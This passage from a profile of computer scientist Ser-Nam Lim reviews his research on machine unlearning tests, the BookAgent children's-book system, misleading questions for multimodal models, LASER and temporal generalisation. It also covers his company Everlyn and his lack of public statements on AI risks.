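Goel and colleagues also proposed two simple unlearning methods as baselines. A neural network processes a picture in a series of layers, and both methods change only the last k. EU-k resets those layers to random values and retrains them without the deletion set, which is the same as full retraining if k covers every layer. CF-k continues training them on the remaining data without resetting them, and relies on catastrophic forgetting to gradually reduce the deletion set's influence.

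A larger k removes more but takes longer. Neither method can remove anything from the early layers, which have learned from the deletion set and stay fixed. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that both methods have the practical advantage of not needing the deletion set itself. A company could erase the files at once instead of keeping them until it does the unlearning.

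One of the paper's experiments tests unlearning methods on a common task, removing an entire class. It compares four earlier methods with EU-10, which retrains the last ten layers, and with full retraining, measuring memorisation, test error and running time. Overall, the two baselines outperformed several popular inexact methods.

A separate experiment compared the tests. The researchers unlearned only the last layer of a network, so every earlier layer still carried the influence of the deletion set. Only the confusion test showed that information had been left behind, probably because changing the last layer alone can stop a model from ever answering "cat", which is enough to pass a test based on removing a class. Swapped labels can make the early layers represent cats and dogs similarly, and a new last layer then has trouble separating them.

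This is good evidence that the older tests can miss a failure. Passing the new test doesn't prove that a method is sound, and the paper describes passing as necessary but not sufficient. A method might remove the confusion completely and still leave enough information for someone to work out which pictures had been in the training data.

### How the finding has held up

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the paper's central warning for image models, though some of their evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed whole classes with several recent methods. They then tested what the earlier layers retained by freezing them and training a new last layer on top, a technique called a linear probe. The table shows accuracy on the removed class, in percent, when they removed one class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar collection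 with 100 classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10, normal output | CIFAR-10, linear probe | CIFAR-100, normal output | CIFAR-100, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 74.40 | 75.00 |
| Fully retrained | 0.00 | 77.35 | 0.00 | 85.20 |
| Random-label | 0.00 | 92.49 | 0.00 | 79.00 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 0.00 | 77.80 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 0.20 | 72.40 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 0.00 | 67.20 |

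Random-label trains the model on the deletion set with random labels, and SalUn refines this by changing only the weights most relevant to that set. SCRUB trains the model so that its outputs differ from the original model's on the deletion set and match them elsewhere. NegGrad+ adjusts the weights to increase the error on the deletion set.

All four methods seem to work perfectly, or nearly so, when judged only by normal output. Gao and colleagues emphasise that the probe recovers close to the original accuracy. The retrained model also scores highly on the probe, although it never saw the removed class. What it learned from other classes is evidently enough to recognise the missing one once someone supplies labelled examples. A high probe score therefore does not prove that a trace of the class remains, and the fair comparison is with the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, Random-label and SalUn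 score about 15 points above it, which suggests that they left something behind. SCRUB and NegGrad+ score below it, and on CIFAR-100 all four methods score below it.

Another of their results supports Goel's last-layer experiment more directly. When they applied existing unlearning methods to the last layer alone, accuracy on the removed class fell about as far as when the methods could change the whole network. A method that leaves the earlier layers unchanged can therefore pass any test that measures only this accuracy.

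Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) found much the same on a larger scale in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*. They removed 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million pictures, and compared how the models represented the same images. After unlearning, every model was closer to the original than to the retrained one. Several methods had changed little besides the last layer, while others had damaged the model's representations so badly that they resembled neither model's. However, similarity to the original is only indirect evidence of a trace. An inexact method starts from the original's weights, while retraining starts from scratch, so some of the resemblance probably has nothing to do with the deletion set.

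Other researchers have found traces without looking inside the model. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, a 2026 conference paper, found that a model retrained without cars may well label a car as a truck, because trucks are the most similar class in its training data. Many unlearning methods suppress the answer "car" without reproducing this pattern, and an attacker can use the difference to detect that the model was once trained on cars. Like the Interclass Confusion test, this attack relies on the particular mistakes a model makes.

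The choice of test examples also matters. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) used membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether an example was ever in the training data. Most earlier evaluations averaged results over randomly chosen examples, but models retain much more about some examples than others, so an average can hide the people most at risk. When the researchers attacked vulnerable pictures, they identified at least 20 percent of those removed by one common method, while wrongly flagging only 1 percent of pictures that had never been in the training data. Random guessing with the same false alarm rate would identify 1 percent. They concluded that most inexact methods do not come close to retraining.

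Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that current tests may both overstate and understate how well unlearning works in language models.

Researchers still use the tools from the 2022 paper. Newatia and colleagues included EU-k and CF-k among the baselines for their method, which they report consistently outperformed them. They also used the Interclass Confusion test for cases where engineers have found only some of the corrupted examples, a problem they credit to a 2024 paper led by Goel.

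Lim does not seem to have continued in this field. The *Ser-Nam Lim* bibliography, which runs to November 2025, lists no titles on unlearning. Even the paper he co-wrote is missing, perhaps because the database recorded the first version, before his name was on it, so other work could be missing too. The bibliography includes two further papers on continual learning, both presented in 2024. One is about labels that arrive late, and the other is about training a classifier from category names alone, using pictures found on the web.

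## What does he do at the University of Central Florida, and what has he said about AI risks?

Lim has been an associate professor of computer science at UCF since autumn 2023 and is a member of the university's AI Initiative. The latest evidence that he works there is a conference paper from July 2026, *BOOKAGENT* by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), which lists UCF as his only affiliation and names him as the corresponding author. Nothing found from autumn 2026 confirms that he is still in the post, but there is no sign that he has left.

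UCF's engineering college says he has published over 100 peer-reviewed papers, while the computer science department says more than 150. Neither of their web pages has a date, but the department's is probably newer because it mentions image retrieval work that appeared at a conference in 2025.

According to the college, his group studies image and video generation, AI for augmented reality, and models that connect pictures with language. No CV, course list or UCF grant has turned up, and the only grants UCF mentions date from his years at GE. Lim mentions his students, but does not name them, in the abstract of UCF's *Next Steps for Generative AI*, a talk he gave on 3 February 2025. He planned to discuss longer videos, more efficient video generation, augmented reality and 3D human poses.

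### Illustrated stories with safety checks

Details tend to drift when AI generates anything long. An image generator may draw a character in a red striped scarf on one page and leave the scarf out on the next. BookAgent, the system described in the July 2026 paper, turns a user's rough draft into an illustrated children's book and is designed to prevent this drift. It divides the work among several AI agents, each with a narrow job. Google's Gemini 3.0 does the reasoning, and another Google model, Nano-Banana, draws the pictures.

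The work has three stages. In the first, one agent rewrites the draft to fit the number of pages, and another checks that the text is suitable for children. If the text fails, the checker explains why and the first agent rewrites it. Other agents then pick out up to five recurring characters, make a reference picture of each, and plan the pages.

In the second stage, the generator draws each page with the reference pictures as a guide. One agent scores how well the picture matches the text (α), another scores how well the characters match their reference pictures (η), and a third decides whether the picture is safe (S = 1) or not (S = 0). The program accepts a picture if

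S = 1, α ≥ τ₁ and η ≥ τ₂,

where τ₁ and τ₂ are minimum scores. Otherwise it adds the criticisms to the instructions and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, it takes the safe picture with the highest α + η. A good match therefore cannot make up for an unsafe picture, though the published rule does not cover the case in which every attempt is unsafe.

In the third stage, an agent checks the whole book for contradictions between pages. Only the faulty pages go back to the second stage.

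Gao and colleagues tested BookAgent on 16 stories of 5 to 20 pages, with strict rules such as an exact number of buttons on a robot's chest. Several AI models scored the results from 1 to 5. The table compares BookAgent with three other systems and with versions of itself that lack some stages.

| System | Characters stay the same | Text matches pictures | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookAgent, all three stages | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
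| BookAgent, first two stages | 2.4 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| BookAgent, first stage only | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| BookAgent, no stages | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| StoryGPT-V | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| StoryGen | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| MovieAgent | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Nearly all the improvement in character consistency comes from the final check of the whole book. The safety score rises only with the first stage, so most of the safety improvement seems to come from checking the text. The later picture checks made no measurable difference to that score.

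The evidence for consistency is stronger than the evidence for safety. The researchers wrote the test stories to strain the system's memory for details, not to provoke unsafe content. Rare failures matter most in a product for children, but they would barely change an average of 4.8. And because BookAgent revises its pictures until AI reviewers approve them, AI judges may favour it. In a small study, parents of children aged 4 to 10 also liked its stories best, so its overall advantage is less likely to be just an effect of the AI judges, but the parents did not rate the stories' safety.

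With all this checking, a 20-page book takes about 18 to 21 minutes at the default setting. The researchers add that the system is most reliable with only a few characters and can still make mistakes that come from the underlying models.

### Models that see correctly but answer wrongly

Lim also works on multimodal large language models, which are chatbot-style systems that accept images as well as text. When one gives a wrong answer about a picture, it may have misread the picture, or it may have read it correctly and been misled by the question. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two causes in *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs*, which appeared at a conference in 2025.

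They wrote 893 pairs of multiple-choice questions by hand, each pair about one picture. The first question asks directly about something visible. The second contains a false assumption, an irrelevant detail or a hypothetical change. In an invented example, a picture shows a red bus, and the first question might ask what colour the bus is, and the second why the blue bus has stopped. Each question has four options, one of them correct.

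Let R be the number of pairs in which a model answers both questions correctly, and F the number in which it gets the direct question right but the misleading one wrong. The two main measures are then

robustness accuracy = R / 893

misleading rate = F / (R + F)

OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, had a robustness accuracy of 65.1 percent and a misleading rate of 19.5 percent. That works out at 722 correct answers to the direct questions, with 141 failures on the misleading questions that went with them. The researchers tested 15 models, including these six:

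| Model | Robustness accuracy | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| Ovis 1.6 9B | 66.7% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 19.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.5% | 35.1% |
| VILA 1.5 13B | 25.8% | 62.3% |

VILA did badly, but much better than chance. A model that guesses both answers has a one in four chance on each, so it gets both right one time in 16, or about 6 percent. The paper mistakenly gives 25 percent as the robustness accuracy of random guessing, which would put VILA at about chance level.

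The misleading rate is also based on the assumption that a model understands a picture if it answers the direct question correctly. Some of those answers must be lucky guesses, so the rate probably overstates how often a model understands a picture and still answers wrongly. All the models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

Liu and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that the training data consists mostly of direct questions, so models are rarely trained to reject a false premise. The other is low attention to the picture, where attention is the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input counts. In the models they examined, the picture received less attention than the question or the standing instructions, and misleading questions lowered attention to the picture further. This fits their explanation, but a correlation between low attention and wrong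 answers does not show that one causes the other.

To deal with the first cause, the researchers built a training set of 112,000 pairs of direct and misleading questions. Robustness accuracy rose by between 2 and 12 percentage points in all five models they retrained. But the published rates imply that two of the models answered fewer direct questions correctly after retraining, down from 749 to 718 for LLaVA-OneVision and from 640 to 600 for LLaVA 1.6. Both models still got both questions right in more pairs than before.

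For the second cause, they proposed two changes that need no retraining. The model can list what is in the picture before answering, or a program can mask the parts of the picture that matter least to the question.

### Learning from captions and from changing data

UCF lists "neurosymbolic" work, which combines neural networks with explicit logic, among Lim's specialities. One example is *LASER*, released in 2023 and presented at a conference in 2025. It trains a network to turn a video into a scene graph, a record of which objects are present, how they relate to each other, and how this changes over time. Labelling every object and relation in every frame by hand would take a lot of work, so LASER learns from ordinary captions. Researchers call this weak supervision because a caption contains only part of the information in a scene graph.

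In one example, a video shows a hand taking a box off a desk. The language model GPT-4, given three worked examples, translates the caption into a statement in a formal language that the researchers designed. In the statement, the box is first on the desk with a hand touching it, and then no longer above the desk. The network separately processes the video and produces a scene graph with a probability for each object and relation. Another program scores how well the graph fits the statement, here 0.95 out of 1.

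The checker's calculation is differentiable, so the training program can compute which small changes to the network's weights would raise the score and train the network without anyone marking where the box or the hand is. The full training formula also includes terms for matching videos with captions, for the timing of events and for consistency of meaning. The researchers report better results than other methods on three video datasets. The method depends on GPT-4 translating each caption correctly, and the network has less to learn from when a caption leaves something out.

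Lim has also continued to work on models that must handle new data, the subject of his continual learning papers with Prabhu and Torr. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) deals with models that become less accurate as the world changes, for instance because people start using words differently. Some earlier methods tried to predict all of a model's future weights, which takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Others predicted only the final layer and left the rest out of date.

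The new method trains a separate copy of one base model on data from each period, and keeps the copies' weights close together. It tracks how the weights have moved over time, estimates where they are heading, and averages the copies, giving more influence to those closest to that estimate. Lim and his co-authors report results up to 69 percent better than earlier methods and up to 60 times greater efficiency, though the typical gain is smaller.

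### Everlyn

Lim also co-founded Everlyn, a company that turns still images into short videos. Walrus, a data storage service that works with Everlyn, names him as co-founder and chief executive in an undated announcement. The announcement compares Everlyn with Google's Veo 3, which was released in May 2025, so it dates from then or later.

Under the partnership, Walrus was to store more than 5,000 existing user-made videos, as well as new ones. Everlyn would also move over 50 gigabytes of training data and other model files to Walrus, some of it from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Walrus keeps records of the stored data on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers, and describes these records as a way to audit what a model was trained on. Everlyn planned to use a blockchain called Sui for payments. A business partner announced these plans, and it is unclear how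 many of them the two companies carried out.

Everlyn overlaps with Lim's academic research. *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs* has eleven authors, and five of them, including Lim, list Everlyn as an affiliation. One of the others, Harry Yang, has also written several papers about video generation with Lim, according to the online bibliography dblp. There is no public record of whether Everlyn's product uses any of that research.

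It is also unclear when Lim co-founded the company, or whether he still runs it. The *BOOKAGENT* paper lists only UCF beside his name, but researchers often leave out a second affiliation, so this is weak evidence that he has left.

### Public statements on AI and its risks

Brief web and news searches for interviews found no statement by Lim about the misuse of AI, misinformation, privacy, regulation or the dangers of advanced AI. The searches did not cover open letters, social media posts or recordings of his talks, where he may well have discussed these subjects.

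Neither of the two statements found in his own words is about AI risks. In the abstract of his 2025 talk, he asks "What can Generative AI do for you?" and describes plans for further research. In the announcement by Walrus, he says Everlyn was changing its storage provider because he expected ordinary cloud services to cost too much in the long term and to "price out many creators".

An undated University of Central Florida expert page describes Lim as working on ways to detect manipulated media that could spread misinformation. His employer's description is the closest thing to a public position from him on the subject. The page also lists large-scale generation among his interests, so the university presents him as working on both making and detecting synthetic media.

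His recent publications are mostly about generating media. The *Ser-Nam Lim* bibliography has at least ten titles from 2024 and 2025 about generating or editing video. One of them, *TalkVid* (2025), presents a dataset for making videos of talking heads from recorded speech, a technique that could also be used to make deepfakes. The last titles clearly about detecting manipulated media date from 2022, when he was at Meta. The expert page may describe unpublished work, or it may be out of date. Lim does not seem to have explained publicly how the two kinds of research fit together.

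Some of Lim's co-authored papers discuss harms. *BOOKAGENT*, for instance, argues that safety checks for children should be part of planning a story, not just a filter at the end. But the paper has five authors and is about one system, so it is not good evidence of what Lim thinks about AI risks in general.
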